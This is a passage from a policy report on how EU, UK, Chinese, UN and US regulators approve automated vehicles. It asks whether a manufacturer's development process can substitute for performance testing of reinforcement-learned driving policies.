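The assessor can check the manufacturer's results. A draft guidance text on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects such documents, would let assessors request more tests and vary the scenarios, even outside the operational design domain. These tests matter for a learned policy because it can do well in the exact scenarios it trained on and fail in slightly different ones.

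The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets binding EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles, so far in small series of at most 1,500 registrations per type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds requirements for approving cars with automated valet parking in unlimited numbers. These cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. Tests include objects behind bends and on ramps, crossing traffic, covered sensors, surfaces that sensors detect poorly, and a lost wireless connection.

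These parking rules give the approval authority a lot of discretion. The manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", which the rules define as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A system that misses crawling toddlers could therefore pass the tests with a larger dummy, unless the authority objects. The rules also don't specify how many times each test must be repeated, and the authority sets the pass marks. Even 20 runs of a scenario without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of 14%.

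Britain has chosen a performance standard in principle. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, self-driving vehicles need a separate authorisation, based on safety principles that must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The law commissions, whose work led to the Act, also considered two other standards, "safer than the average human driver" and "as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident". The Scottish Law Commission records the view that all three were too low. In 2025 the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, expects the new UN rules to help bring self-driving vehicles to British roads.

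According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. It covers systems that may hand control back to a person and systems that must reach a safe stop by themselves. China's industry ministry says GB 44721 adds standardised test scenarios to the UN approach, according to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026). Common scenarios make manufacturers easier to compare, but a developer can also train a policy on them.

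The UN vote did not change US law by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start incorporating the Global Technical Regulation into its own rules, but may decline if it explains why in writing. The agency asked the public whether the draft is feasible, beneficial and compatible with existing US standards. US states also regulate driverless cars. California, for example, requires permits.

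### Few special rules for learned controllers

None of these approval regimes appears to have a separate procedure for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The EU's parking tests are the same for a neural network and a hand-written planner. The high-risk requirements in the EU's AI Act do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A French research project, PRISSMA, has drafted approval requirements specifically for AI-based systems, but they are not law.

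The UN forum's group on AI is working on a reference document due in June 2027. A text from this work, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists reinforcement learning as one of the main approaches to AI. It rules out learning during everyday driving and treats every retrained network as a new version that must be validated and assessed again before it reaches cars. Companies could still retrain networks centrally and then send out an update, which is the usual practice.

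### Can a good process replace performance evidence?

There is a strong case for judging the manufacturer's process, because nobody can drive a new system enough before approval to measure its rate of fatal crashes. Process checks can begin from the start, cover later updates, and catch mistakes that have little to do with the neural network. In the Nashville test, the listed problems came from the connections between car, policy and server, where version control and systematic fault tests help. Fixed performance tests, however, can become training material, because a developer can rebuild a published scenario in the simulator and train the policy until it passes, without making it safer elsewhere.

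A careful development process doesn't determine how a learned policy will drive. A reviewer can read code written to meet a requirement and see what the car will do, but can't learn this from a training plan. Li and colleagues' three parking policies had almost the same scores in simulation, but one never parked the real car, while another usually did. The paperwork for the failed policy could have looked as good as the paperwork for the successful one, and the difference appeared only when the policies drove the real car.

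The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) made a similar point about the draft EU rules. It argued that for a vehicle that will drive in several countries, an audit of how well it follows their traffic rules is not enough, and that this must also be checked in real driving in those countries. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes the UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but regards them as a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

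The case for requiring performance evidence is stronger where engineers can collect it. For parking at walking pace, an authority could reasonably demand tens of thousands of recorded attempts, with a fixed software version and a clear definition of a collision. For fast driving among other people, engineers cannot collect that much data before approval, so the safety argument has to rely more on the process at first. Approval would have to start with few vehicles and a narrow operational design domain, and expand only as crash data for the current software accumulate.
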